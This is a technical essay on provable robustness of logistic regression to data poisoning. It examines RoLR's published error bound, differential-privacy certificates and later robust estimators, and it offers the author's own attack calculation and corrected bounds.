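# Certified robustness of logistic regression to data poisoning: RoLR and differentially private learning

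## Logistic regression, data poisoning and what a guarantee states

Logistic regression is a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a message is spam, from numerical features. In a data poisoning attack, someone alters, adds or deletes training data to make the fitted model wrong. A defence that withstands known attacks may still fail against new ones. Certified robustness is a stronger property because it requires a proof that no attack up to a stated size can do more than a stated amount of damage.

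Two families of methods have such proofs for logistic regression. Robust estimators drop suspicious examples or limit their weight. *Robust Logistic Regression and Classification* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2014) introduced one of them, RoLR. Differentially private learners add random noise, which limits how far any single example can shift the result. The two kinds of guarantee bound different quantities, and both weaken as the attacker controls more of the data.

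### The model and its fit

A training example is a pair (x, y), where x is a vector of d features and the label y is +1 or −1. The model has a parameter vector θ with one weight per feature, and it assigns the positive label the probability

P(y = +1 | x) = σ(θ·x), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

An intercept is simply the weight of an extra feature fixed at 1. The loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed label:

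ℓ(θ; x, y) = log(1 + e^(−y θ·x)).

The maximum-likelihood fit is the θ that minimises the average loss over the n training examples. Practitioners often add a penalty (Λ/2)‖θ‖² to keep the weights small.

At the minimum of the unpenalised loss, the gradients of the examples sum to zero. Each example's gradient is −y σ(−y θ·x) x, which is its feature vector x multiplied by −y and by the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. This probability is at most 1, but a single example's gradient can still be arbitrarily large because the length of x has no limit.

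A toy model with one feature and no intercept illustrates this. It is fitted to twenty examples, all at x = 1 or x = −1. The label has the same sign as the feature in sixteen examples and the opposite sign in four. The fit solves σ(θ) = 16/20, so θ = log 4 ≈ 1.39. We then add a twenty-first example and refit. The "pull" below is the size of the new example's gradient at the old θ.

| Example added | Pull at the old fit | New slope θ | P(y = +1) at x = 1 |
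|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| x = 1, y = −1 | 0.8 | 1.16 | 0.76 |
| x = 10, y = +1 | 0.00001 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| x = 10, y = −1 | 10.0 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| x = 20, y = −1 | 20.0 | −0.04 | 0.49 |

A wrong label at an ordinary feature value does modest harm, and an extreme feature value with the right label does none, but an example with both an extreme value and a wrong label wipes out the slope. At θ = 0, the twenty original examples contribute a total of +6 to the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the slope. The poisoned example subtracts half its feature value, so any value above x = 12 reverses the gradient's sign.

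As the outlier is moved still further out, the slope returns towards zero rather than going to minus infinity, and the model ends up ignoring its only feature. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, proved that this happens generally in models with an intercept. If the clean data have a finite fit, added outliers can never drive it to infinity, but two well-placed outliers per feature can bring all the slopes as close to zero as the attacker likes. With 10 features and 1,000 clean examples, 20 added outliers are enough, a poisoned fraction of about 2%. The breakdown point (the poisoned fraction at which an estimator's error becomes arbitrarily bad) therefore tends to zero as the data set grows. Croux and colleagues add that slopes shrinking to zero are harder to notice than slopes growing without bound, because the standard errors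 do not grow without bound too.

They also tried it on a classic data set of 39 observations about blood vessels constricting after a breath. The clean slopes were 5.22 and 4.63. Adding one point far enough out on the wrong side pulled both slopes towards zero, and the share of correct classifications fell close to 50%. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (Chi and Scott, 2018) shows that this shrinkage can also obscure which features matter. Chi and Scott simulated data with one relevant feature and 999 irrelevant ones, and ran a fit that drops features with small weights. As they added five and then ten outliers, the relevant feature's weight shrank until it was hard to distinguish from the weights of the irrelevant ones.

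This can happen without an attacker. *Robust Estimation in Generalised Linear Models* (2014) reanalyses data on 33 leukaemia patients. One patient, who survived for a long time despite a white-cell count of 100,000, noticeably influences the maximum-likelihood fit.

### Why extreme features stayed a problem

Statisticians knew of the weakness decades before RoLR. Pregibon's *Logistic Regression Diagnostics* (1981) called the fit "extremely sensitive" to outlying responses and to extreme points in feature space. His robust estimator, in the form that Feng and colleagues give, keeps a loss t unchanged up to a cutoff c and replaces it with 2√(tc) − c above that. For a mislabelled example far from the rest, t is roughly |θx|, so the replacement reduces the example's pull on the fit from |x| to about √(c|x|/|θ|), which grows more slowly with |x| but still without limit. Statisticians call an example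 with extreme features a high-leverage example, and a mislabelled high-leverage example a bad leverage point.

In *Conditionally Unbiased Bounded Influence Estimation in General Regression Models*, Künsch, Stefanski and Carroll capped the product itself at a chosen level for every example, using weights that depend on leverage and residual together. They measured robustness by the influence function, the effect on the fit of an infinitesimal share of bad data. Capping it limits the effect of one stray observation but gives no bound when an adversary controls a tenth of the data. They left the breakdown properties of the more aggressive variants for later study. According to Feng and colleagues, the breakdown points of the robust estimators before RoLR generally shrink in inverse proportion to the number of features.

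A cruder remedy is to give zero weight to every example with extreme features, whatever its label. Croux and colleagues did this by measuring each example's distance from the bulk of the data, using estimates of centre and spread that outliers cannot easily distort. When they added 11 bad leverage points to samples of 100, the weighted fit stayed almost unbiased while the ordinary one failed. However, Valdora and Yohai (2026), in *Robust estimation in generalized linear models based on the normal quantiles*, warn that such weights may nearly eliminate good high-leverage examples, which increases the influence of outliers with ordinary features. They use the weights only for logistic regression, where they consider the need for them established.

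### What the attacker may change

Flipping labels is the mildest attack. A flip at x changes that example's gradient by exactly x, so the feature vectors already in the data limit what the attacker can do. *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) reaches the same conclusion through influence functions. It finds that contaminating the label has bounded influence, but that misclassified points have large influence when their features tend to infinity. An attacker who can also choose the features can have unlimited influence unless the learner bounds it. RoLR discards feature vectors above a length threshold, and private learners typically assume bounded examples.

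In *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, Victoria-Feser (2002) found that corrupting 1% of either the labels or the feature values could bias the maximum-likelihood fit. She simulated samples of 50 and 100 observations with two features, then flipped some labels or set some feature values to 10. The effect varied a good deal with the true parameters. At one setting the fit stayed nearly unbiased with up to 5% of labels flipped, and she could not explain the difference. Average-case results like these are a poor guide to the worst case, which a certificate has to cover.

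The effect of poisoning also depends on whether the attacker adds examples or replaces them. Adding examples leaves all the clean ones in place, which keeps the fit finite, but replacement can remove the clean examples that do this. In the toy data, an attacker who swaps the four disagreeing examples for agreeing ones leaves a training set that a positive slope separates perfectly, and the likelihood then keeps rising as θ goes to infinity. A penalty on ‖θ‖² keeps the estimate finite, but the poisoned examples still distort it.

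Attack models also differ in what the attacker knows. In *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, Kamath (2025) contrasts two standard models. Under Huber contamination, the attacker chooses the distribution that some of the examples come from, without seeing the clean sample. Under strong contamination, the attacker sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to replace, up to the allowed share, and so can remove the most informative ones. RoLR's theorem assumes n clean examples that follow the model, plus arbitrary corrupted ones, so it does not directly cover an attacker who chooses which clean examples to remove. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) consider an attacker who can alter, add or delete up to k examples and who knows the full training set and the learning algorithm, but not the random noise drawn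 during training.

Papers also differ in how they measure the amount of poisoned data. The poisoned fraction α is the attacker's share of all training examples. Feng and colleagues use the outlier ratio r, the number of corrupted examples per clean one, so α = r/(1 + r). With 1,000 clean examples and 100 corrupted ones, r is 0.10 and α is 100/1,100, or 9.1%. The gap widens as r grows, with r = 0.25 giving α = 20%, r = 0.56 giving α = 36%, and r = 1 meaning that half the data is corrupted. Unlike α, r can exceed 1; for example, r = 1.2 gives α = 54.5%.

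### Four things a certificate may bound

One kind of certificate bounds the distance ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ between the fitted parameters and the true ones. This requires a true θ* to exist, so the clean examples must come from a logistic model, and the proofs usually need assumptions about the features too. RoLR's theorem is of this kind and requires features with thin tails, like those of a bell curve. Feng and colleagues rescale the true vector to length one and search only among vectors no longer than that. The distance therefore never exceeds 2, so a bound of 2 or more adds no information.

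Expected loss is the average loss on a fresh example, and a bound on it is closer to what a user of the model cares about. Such a bound requires the clean training data and the future data to come from the same distribution, but in principle it can hold even if the logistic model is wrong. Feng and colleagues, however, derive their bound from the parameter distance, so it relies on all the assumptions of the distance bound. They also define loss as σ(y θ·x), the probability of the observed label, without the negative logarithm in the definition above.

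Ma and colleagues let the attacker choose a cost function C(θ) that is small when the attack succeeds. C can be half the squared distance from θ to the parameter vector the attacker wants the learner to produce, or it can reward errors on selected test items. J is the expected value of C over the learner's random noise, and a certificate is a lower bound on J that holds for any change of k examples. The proof only compares one training set with another, so the certificate needs no assumption about where the clean data came from. The certificate also doesn't show whether the clean fit was any good, since even a learner that ignores its data and outputs random numbers is immune to poisoning.

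The narrowest certificate covers a single prediction. It guarantees that, for a given training set and test input, the predicted label stays the same under every attack of at most k changes. This guarantee also holds without assumptions about the origin of the data, but extending "80% of the test inputs have certificates" to a claim about future inputs again requires random sampling. The cost function of Ma and colleagues comes close to this case when the attacker's list of test items has a single entry, although it limits the average loss on that item and does not fix the label.

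Kamath distinguishes the two fields in the same way. Researchers who study contamination assume that the clean data are random and that someone has modified a fraction of them, and they aim for a small error. Privacy researchers allow an arbitrary data set and aim to keep the distribution of the output nearly the same when one point changes.

### Differential privacy and group privacy

A differentially private learner M is a randomised procedure: run twice on the same training set D, it produces different parameter vectors. Two training sets are neighbours if they differ in one example. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D̃ and every set S of parameter vectors,

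P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D̃) ∈ S) + δ.

With δ = 0 the learner is ε-differentially private, which is the stricter form. The inequality holds in both directions because either training set can be D. A small ε makes the two distributions nearly the same, so an observer of the output can infer little about any one person's record. It also limits how much a poisoner who controls that record can change the distribution of the output.

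Poisoners usually change more than one example. Ma and colleagues treat k changes as k single steps, each from one training set to a neighbouring one, and apply the one-step bound k times. The general principle is called group privacy. When δ = 0, the factors multiply, so e^ε becomes e^(kε). When δ > 0, the slack also grows from δ to δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is about 16 times the original δ for ε = 0.1 and k = 10.

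Suppose that ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, and let S be the set of parameter vectors that misclassify one particular email. When trained on clean data, the learner outputs a vector in S with probability 1%. One poisoned example multiplies that probability by at most e^0.1 ≈ 1.105, so it stays below 1.11%. Ten poisoned examples multiply it by at most e ≈ 2.72, which raises the upper bound to 2.7%. With 39, the bound is 49%, so the correct label is still more likely. With 40, it is 55%, and the guarantee no longer ensures that the correct label is more likely. Forty examples are 4% of a training set of 1,000 but only 0.04% of one of 100,000, so at a fixed ε, the fraction of poisoned examples for which this guarantee is useful shrinks as the data set grows.

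## The RoLR algorithm and its published error bound

RoLR discards examples with very long feature vectors, then maximises a trimmed objective. An attacker with about 3% of the data can force a larger parameter error than the published bound allows, although a weaker guarantee still holds. Feng and colleagues were therefore wrong to conclude that the bound stays informative until outliers make up 36% of the data.

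### The objective

RoLR builds on a method that Plan and Vershynin (2012), in *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression*, designed for data with clean features. The method gives each example the score y θ·x, where θ is a candidate parameter vector. The score is positive when θ puts the example on the side of its label, and its size grows with the length of x. The method chooses the θ with the highest total score from a set of allowed vectors. If that set is the unit ball (all vectors of length at most 1), the answer is the sum of yx over all examples, rescaled to length 1. The method doesn't compute a likelihood, and it still works when each label flips at random with probability nearly one half. But one example with an extremely long x can dominate the sum, and Feng and colleagues designed RoLR to prevent this.

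RoLR first discards every example whose feature vector has length T or more. For features of variance 1,

T = 4√(log d + log n).

With d = 20 and n = 1,000, T is 12.6. A typical clean example has length √20 ≈ 4.5, well below T, so RoLR keeps it. RoLR then picks the θ in the unit ball that maximises the sum of the n smallest scores. Because n counts only the clean examples, the sum leaves out up to rn of the highest scores.

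The trimming idea comes from *Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit* (Chen, Caramanis and Mannor, 2013). For each feature, their method multiplies the feature's value by the response in every example and discards the products that are largest in absolute value, as many as there are outliers. Any corrupted product that survives is then no larger in absolute value than some discarded clean product, which limits the damage. RoLR instead sorts the scores by their signed value. Suppose three clean examples score 0.9, 0.5 and −0.2 under some θ, and one outlier scores −12. Trimming by absolute value would drop the −12, but RoLR keeps the three smallest scores, so it drops the 0.9 and keeps the outlier.

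So RoLR trims away the examples that agree most strongly with θ and keeps those that disagree most. The sum of the n smallest signed scores is a concave function of θ, so an algorithm can maximise it without getting stuck in a local optimum. *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (Awasthi, Kong and colleagues, 2022) analyses an estimator that does the opposite. It keeps the examples with the highest likelihood and drops the worst-fitting ones, which makes the optimisation problem non-convex.

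Without the length threshold T, a single outlier could defeat RoLR. An outlier with feature vector Mθ* and label −1 scores −M θ·θ*. For large M, this outweighs all the clean examples for any θ that points towards θ*, and the trimming never removes it. The threshold therefore provides all the protection against outliers of this kind. Chen and colleagues had warned, when discussing convex methods for linear regression, that discarding large values does not stop cleverer corruption.

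### Solving it as a linear programme

For a fixed θ, the sum of the n smallest scores equals the smallest possible value of Σ tᵢ yᵢ θ·xᵢ when the weights tᵢ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to n. The minimum puts weight 1 on the n smallest scores and 0 on the rest. RoLR therefore has to maximise over θ a quantity that is itself a minimum over the weights. Linear programming duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, with one new variable ν for the condition on the total weight and a variable ξᵢ for each cap tᵢ ≤ 1. The result is a single maximisation:

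maximise −nν − Σ ξᵢ subject to yᵢ θ·xᵢ + ν + ξᵢ ≥ 0, ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ‖θ‖ ≤ 1.

The optimization problem is linear except for its last constraint, which is quadratic. Feng and colleagues point out that an ordinary PC can solve linear programs with up to a million variables, and they contrast this with iterative reweighting, the usual method for fitting logistic regression.

The published version of the programme contains a mistake. Feng and colleagues require the weights to add up to at most n, rather than exactly n, which adds the constraint ν ≥ 0 to the dual. The objective then cannot exceed zero, and it equals zero when θ, ν and every ξᵢ are zero, so the zero vector always solves the programme as printed. Allowing ν to be negative fixes this. Their code must have solved the correct version, because they report an error of 0.13 on clean simulated data and the zero vector has an error of 1.

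### Two lemmas about clean examples

The proof depends on η, the average of y θ*·x over clean examples, where θ* is the true parameter vector. Lemma 3 gives η as the average of sech²(g/2), where sech is the hyperbolic secant and g is a normal random variable. In the simplest case, g has variance 1 and the formula gives 0.826. This is impossible because y θ*·x never exceeds |θ*·x|, whose average is 0.798. Plan and Vershynin derive the same quantity with an additional factor of ½, which gives η ≈ 0.413. The error does not affect the theorem, which uses only the lemma's lower bound of 0.262 and upper bound of 0.464, because the corrected value lies between them.

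Lemma 4 extends this to other parameter vectors. For any θ in the unit ball, the average clean score is η θ·θ*. This is lower than the average for θ* by η(1 − θ·θ*), which is at least (η/2)‖θ − θ*‖². A vector that scores nearly as well as θ* on clean data must therefore be close to θ*, so maximising scores can recover the parameters of a logistic model.

Feng and colleagues state this lemma for any thin-tailed features, with any covariance, but in general it holds only if the distribution of the features is the same in every direction, as with uncorrelated normal features of equal variance. For example, if two uncorrelated normal features have standard deviations 1 and 2 and equal true weights, the vector with the highest average score has weights in the ratio 1:4 and lies 0.53 from θ*. This error would remain even with unlimited clean data, whereas the bound in Theorem 1 would tend to zero.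 Plan and Vershynin assume normal features, and for correlated ones they change the constraint set using the covariance matrix. The calculations below assume uncorrelated normal features of variance 1, as in Feng and colleagues' simulations.

### Theorem 1 in numbers

With η₋ = 0.262 and η₊ = 0.464 for the two bounds on η, and with no extra noise in the model, Theorem 1 states that

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ 2r η₊/η₋ + (2(r + 4 + 5√r)/η₋) √(d/n) + (8r/η₋) √((log d + log n)/n).

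The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 4exp(−cn/8), where c is an unspecified constant. The first term is the lasting effect of the outliers. The second is mostly ordinary sampling error, which is present even when r = 0. The third reflects how long an outlier's feature vector can be and still pass the threshold.

As n grows with d fixed, the second and third terms vanish. Since 0.464/0.262 ≈ 1.77, the bound becomes

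‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ 3.54r.

Since the error cannot exceed 2, the bound is informative only if 3.54r < 2, or r < 0.56. As a share of all the data, this is 0.56/1.56 ≈ 36%, which Feng and colleagues call the breakdown point.

A maximum error of 2 is a lenient standard, because the zero vector, which ignores the data, always has error exactly 1. A bound between 1 and 2 therefore allows an estimate worse than the zero vector. The bound is below 1 only when r is under 0.28, which corresponds to a poisoned fraction under 22%.

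These figures also assume unlimited data. The table gives the values of all three terms for r = 0.1 (a poisoned fraction of 9.1%) and d = 20.

| Clean examples n | First term | Second term | Third term | Total bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 6.13 | 0.30 | 6.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.35 | 1.94 | 0.11 | 2.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.56 |

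With 1,000 clean examples, the total is more than three times the largest possible error, so the bound is vacuous. The total drops below 2 at roughly 15,500 examples and below 1 only at a little over 100,000. Even with no outliers, the second term alone is 4.3 at n = 1,000. One of the conference's reviewers wrote that such bounds are probably too loose for quantitative use but help with qualitative interpretation. The qualitative claim is that RoLR tolerates a constant fraction of outliers, regardless of n and d.

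### An attack just inside the threshold

The following calculation, which is new and unpublished, checks that claim. The attacker gives every outlier the label −1 and the feature vector Tθ*, shortened slightly so that it passes the threshold. An attacker who does not know θ* can estimate it from other clean data. Under a candidate θ, each outlier scores −T θ·θ*, while clean examples score 0.413 θ·θ* on average.

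The sum of the n smallest scores is no larger than the sum over any other selection of n examples. Select all rn outliers and a random (1 − r)n of the clean examples. For every θ with θ·θ* > 0, the RoLR objective is then at most

n θ·θ* ((1 − r)·0.413 − rT).

Once the bracket is negative, every θ with θ·θ* > 0 has a negative objective. The zero vector's objective is 0, so none of them can be the maximizer. Any vector with θ·θ* ≤ 0 is at least 1 away from θ*, so the attack forces an error of at least 1.

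The bracket is negative when r exceeds 0.413/(T + 0.413). For d = 20 and n = 1,000, T is 12.6 and the limit on r is 3.2%. For n = 1,000,000, T is 16.4 and the limit is 2.5%. The true limits are slightly lower because RoLR removes the highest clean scores rather than a random selection. The calculation also replaces the average over the clean sample with its expected value, but with a million examples the difference is only about √(d/n) ≈ 0.0045.

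For r = 3% and n = 1,000,000, Theorem 1 implies an error below 0.28 with near certainty, but the attack produces an error of about 1. At n = 1,000, the theorem's bound exceeds 2, so the attack does not formally contradict it, though the attack works just as well. Feng and colleagues drew the outliers in their simulations at random and did not test this placement.

Since T grows with both n and d, the tolerated fraction shrinks towards zero, though very slowly. A different threshold would not make the fraction constant, because any T that keeps typical clean examples must be at least about √d, and the attack then succeeds once r exceeds roughly 0.413/(√d + 0.413). This limit is 8.5% for 20 features, 4.0% for 100 and 1.3% for 1,000. Even with the best T, RoLR's breakdown point therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, compared with 1/d for the earlier estimators.

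### The missing factor of √n

The conflict most likely comes from how the paper scales the features. Feng and colleagues follow Chen and colleagues in assuming features of variance 1/n rather than 1, so their published threshold is 4√((log d + log n)/n), which is smaller than the one above by a factor of √n.

In linear regression this convention is harmless because Chen and colleagues scale the response in the same way. The product of a feature and a response is then about 1/n in size, in both clean and corrupted examples, and the sum of the n clean products does not depend on n. The outlier term in their error bound is proportional to r√s log d, where s is the number of features with non-zero weights, and it does not shrink as n grows. They can tolerate about n/(√s log d) outliers, which is well short of a constant fraction of the examples.

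In logistic regression the labels are ±1, and no one can rescale them. In the third term of Theorem 1, the reach of an outlier carries the factor 1/√n, but the η₋ in the denominator is the value for features of variance 1. Putting both on the same scale multiplies the term by √n and gives

(8r/η₋) √(log d + log n).

For r = 0.1, d = 20 and n = 1,000,000, this is 12.5, whereas the published term is 0.0125. The third term is then far larger than the other two and grows with n. Feng and colleagues put all their proofs in a supplement, so this diagnosis is based on the form of the published bound and not on a specific faulty line.

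The theorem also fails if the variance is 1/n throughout. θ*·x would then have a standard deviation of 1/√n, so with a million examples the labels would be almost fair coin flips. The sum of the vectors yx would have a component of about ½ in the direction of θ* and a random component of length √d, so RoLR could not find θ* even in clean data.

Later work is consistent with this reading. *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation* (2019) gives a bound for sparse logistic regression with trimmed gradients. Its outlier term is proportional to the corrupted share times log(nd), so it also does not vanish with more data. RoLR took its trimming from sparse linear regression, and *High Dimensional Robust Sparse Regression* (2018) still presented its algorithm as the first in that setting to withstand a constant fraction of outliers in the features. The abstract by Feng and colleagues in the conference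 proceedings claims robustness to "a constant fraction of adversarial outliers" and carries no correction.

### A guarantee that survives

A corrected version of the bound can be derived as follows, which is also a new calculation. Assume that all clean examples pass the threshold, and let A be the n examples with the smallest scores under θ*. RoLR's objective is at least as high at its estimate θ̂ as at θ*, where it equals the total score on A. The objective at θ̂ is also no larger than the total score of θ̂ on A, because the sum of the n smallest scores never exceeds the sum over any other n examples. The total score on A is therefore at least as high under θ̂ as under θ*.

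A differs from the set of clean examples in at most rn places, where an outlier has taken the place of a clean example. All these examples have feature vectors shorter than T, so changing the parameters from θ* to θ̂ changes each of their scores by at most T‖θ̂ − θ*‖. On the clean examples, θ̂ therefore trails θ* by at most 2rnT‖θ̂ − θ*‖ in total. By Lemma 4, it has to trail by at least n(η/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖², apart from sampling error. Dividing both sides by ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ and adding a typical value for the sampling error gives approximately

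‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ (4rT + 2√(d/n))/η, with η ≈ 0.413.

The division also justifies the step from Lemma 4, which bounds the squared distance, to Theorem 1, which bounds the distance itself. The step needs justification because, for errors below 1, a bound on the distance is stronger than the same bound on its square. When r = 0, the right-hand side of Theorem 1 is (8/η₋)√(d/n), and Plan and Vershynin give essentially the same expression as a bound on the squared distance. The missing square is therefore not the source of the conflict.

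For d = 20 and n = 1,000,000, the corrected bound is about 159r + 0.02. It allows an error of 0.18 with 0.1% outliers and 0.82 with 0.5%. From about 0.6%, it no longer guarantees a better result than the zero vector, and the attack succeeds at 2.5%. With only 1,000 clean examples, sampling error adds 0.68 to the bound, so the total stays below 1 for at most two outliers. In these examples, RoLR bounds the error an attacker can cause with arbitrary features only when the poisoned fraction is well below 1%.

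### The reviewers' questions

In the published reviews, one reviewer noticed that the threshold T tends to zero as n grows, which would seem to discard more and more data, and asked what share of the examples it removes in practice. Feng and colleagues replied that the variance of the clean features shrinks at the same rate under their assumption, and that the threshold removed no clean examples in the simulations. However, those simulations use features of variance 1. For n = 1,000 and d = 20, the published formula gives T ≈ 0.4, which would have removed practically every example, so Feng and colleagues must have rescaled either the features or T.

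Another reviewer asked how a lemma about the largest |Xᵢ| could apply when Xᵢ is a vector. The authors replied that this was a typo and that Xᵢ is a single number. But the algorithm uses the lemma's bound as a threshold for the length of the whole feature vector, and that length is about √d even if every individual feature is small. T therefore begins to delete typical clean examples once

d > 16(log d + log n).

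This happens at about 195 features for n = 1,000 and at about 313 for n = 1,000,000. With 1,000 features and a million examples, T is 18.2 and nearly all clean examples have lengths between 29 and 34. RoLR would discard essentially all of them, so an attacker who submits vectors shorter than T would supply the whole remaining training set. The theorem should cover this case, since d/n is only 0.001.

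The reviewer who asked about T also asked why RoLR needs a threshold at all, since examples with large features should have large scores and be dropped. The reviewer described RoLR as summing the contributions that are smallest "in absolute terms", but that is the trimming rule of Chen and colleagues. RoLR keeps a mislabeled example with large features, because its score is large and negative. The authors replied only that the threshold limits the size of the remaining outliers. In the paper, they attribute more of the robustness to the trimmed objective than to the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with an objective that always keeps the most damaging outliers.

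The same reviewer asked what happens if the outliers are less conspicuous, so that more of them go undetected. Feng and colleagues answered that smaller outliers have a smaller effect, but that they could not say definitely what the net result would be. The attack above uses the most harmful compromise, in which the outliers are as large as the threshold permits and all pull in the same direction.

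Two reviewers objected that users have to know the number of outliers in advance. Feng and colleagues replied that an upper bound is enough, and that users can assume half of all examples are outliers. In their view, this assumption loses some useful clean examples, which increases the error in proportion to √(1/n).

This advice fails even on clean data. In a logistic model whose true vector θ* has length 1, about a third of the clean examples have a negative score under θ*, because labels are random and often disagree with the sign of θ*·x. If RoLR keeps only the lower half of the scores, it keeps all the negative ones and the smallest positive ones, and the kept scores average about −0.31. Every other direction gives a lower average, while the zero vector gives 0, so with enough data RoLR returns the zero vector. A similar calculation shows that on clean data the assumed share of outliers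 must stay below about 27%, so an upper bound on the number of outliers is safe only if it is fairly tight.

### Risk bounds and binary classification

Feng and colleagues also derive bounds on prediction loss. The logistic function changes gradually, so nearby parameter vectors give similar probabilities, and the loss differs by at most the distance between the vectors times the size of the features. In their first corollary, they therefore multiply the bound of Theorem 1 by X = 4√((log d + log n)/n) to limit the excess loss on the clean training examples. In the second, they extend the result to new examples by adding a standard term for the complexity of the model class, which shrinks like 1/√n.

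The factor X again depends on the features having variance 1/n. It tends to zero as n grows, so the corollaries would guarantee a vanishing excess loss however large the outlier ratio is. For features of variance 1, X equals the threshold T from above. With r = 0.1, d = 20 and a million examples, the first corollary's bound is then 16.4 × 0.56 ≈ 9.2. Using the fact that the logistic function's slope is at most ¼ would lower this to 2.3, but the loss never exceeds 1, so neither bound is informative.

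Theorem 2 covers labels given by the sign of θ*·x, possibly with noise added before the sign is taken. Clean labels then agree more strongly with the features, and without noise the average clean score is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, nearly twice the logistic value. Feng and colleagues can calculate this average exactly, so the ratio η₊/η₋ disappears and the leading term falls from 3.54r to 2r. They do not bound the misclassification rate directly, because it can jump when the parameters change slightly, and they suggest smoother substitutes such as the hinge loss.

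The other two terms have the same form as in Theorem 1, including the factor of 1/√n. The attack still applies, with 0.80 in place of 0.413. With 20 features, it succeeds when r exceeds 6.0% for 1,000 clean examples, or 4.6% for a million.

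## Error bounds for later robust estimators

RoLR checks the length of each feature vector separately, so many moderately long outliers can pass and pull the estimate in the same direction. Later estimators compare the examples with one another. Given enough data, their published error bounds grow in proportion to √α or, under stronger assumptions, to α times a logarithm. Most of the proofs leave their constants unspecified, so their bounds can't be calculated for a particular data set. Three results from 2025 and 2026 extend the theory, but none bounds the parameter error of logistic regression on poisoned data.

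### Robust gradient descent

Gradient descent fits a logistic regression by repeatedly moving θ a short step against the average gradient of the loss. A single outlier can dominate that average. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) replaces only that average, using existing methods for estimating a mean from contaminated data to estimate the mean gradient of the clean distribution.

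Their mean estimator, which they adapted from work by Lai and colleagues, relies on the fact that outliers that shift a mean far in some direction also increase the variance in that direction. It discards the gradients that lie far from a rough centre and computes the covariance of the rest. It takes the ordinary average in the half of the directions with the least variance, then repeats the procedure within the other half until a single direction remains.

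A short calculation explains the size of the error. Suppose a share α of the gradients are outliers at distance D from the clean mean, all in one direction. They shift the mean by αD and add about αD² to the variance. If the added variance must stay below a constant to avoid detection, D is at most about 1/√α and the shift is at most about √α. The estimator halves the dimension of the space about log₂ d times, and each round can add an error of this size. These errors are perpendicular, so their squares add, and the total error is of order √(α log d).

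Prasad and colleagues then show that gradient descent tolerates inexact gradients. In logistic regression, each gradient is x times a number between −1 and 1, so its variance has a bound that does not depend on θ. A single bound on the robust gradient's error b therefore holds at every step. Each step shrinks the distance to θ* by a constant factor and adds an error proportional to b, so the iterates settle in a small ball around θ*.

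The printed theorem gives the radius of this ball as b/(1 − κ), where κ is the shrinkage factor, but this omits the step size. Take a quadratic loss in one parameter with curvature ¼ and a gradient error that always equals b. The prescribed step size is 4 and κ is 0, so the printed bound is b, but the iterates settle at a distance of 4b. The logistic loss also has curvature of at most ¼ when the features have variance 1, so the omission matters here. It does not change the rate, because the corollary for logistic regression has an unspecified constant C anyway. With unlimited data and enough steps, the corollary states that

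‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C√(α log d).

The corollary assumes Huber contamination, so the attacker does not see the clean sample. The features need bounded eighth moments, which permits much heavier tails than RoLR's theorem. The parameters must lie in a bounded set, because the curvature of the logistic loss vanishes as θ grows. The proof uses a fresh batch of examples for each step, which Prasad and colleagues regard as a convenience that a more complex proof could avoid. The poisoned fraction α must be below another unspecified constant, and the analyst has to supply α. Prasad and colleagues suggest fitting the model with several values of α and comparing the fits in pairs on held-out data. Choosing the fit with the lowest average loss would not work, because the held-out data also contain outliers.

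The bound stays below a fixed level only if α shrinks in proportion to 1/log d as d grows, which is much slower than the 1/√d of RoLR. However, the sampling error is large: with 20 features, a million examples, α = 1% and a 5% chance of failure, the sampling part of the published bound is about 0.17, while √α is 0.1. The bound multiplies both by C√(log d), and splitting the data into batches increases the sampling part.

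In simulations, Prasad and colleagues flipped the labels of one class and made those examples' feature values much larger. As the number of features grew, the ordinary fit came to misclassify nearly all of the clean test data. The robust version's error grew roughly linearly with α, which is better than √α. The corollary does not cover this case, however, because the clean labels were a fixed function of the features, which no finite θ* can produce.

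Ioannou, Pydi and Loh (2023), in *Robust empirical risk minimization via Newton's method*, put the running time of the robust mean at about d³. Their own method, which also estimates the curvature robustly, needs fewer steps to reach a similar ball around θ* because it converges quadratically once it gets close.

### Iterative trimmed maximum likelihood

Awasthi and colleagues analyse an older heuristic, which alternates between dropping the worst-fitting examples and refitting. It first discards the αn examples with the largest labels, a step meant for counts and other numerical responses. Starting from θ = 0, it then keeps the (1 − 2α)n examples with the highest likelihood under the current θ, refits on those, and repeats until the likelihood barely improves. (The accompanying text gives the number kept as (1 − α)n, but only that many remain after the first step, so nothing would be left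 to drop.)

Their theorem for binomial regression covers responses that count successes in m trials. The attacker sees the whole sample and replaces the labels of a share α of the examples. The features must have thin tails, and n must be at least of order d/α², which makes the ordinary sampling error no larger than about α. The error is then at most of order

α √(log(m/α) · log(1/α) / m).

For logistic regression, m = 1, so the two logarithms are equal and the expression reduces to α log(1/α). Leaving out the unknown constant, this is 0.046 for α = 1% and 0.15 for α = 5%. The number of refits is at most of order 1/α², or about 10,000 for α = 1%.

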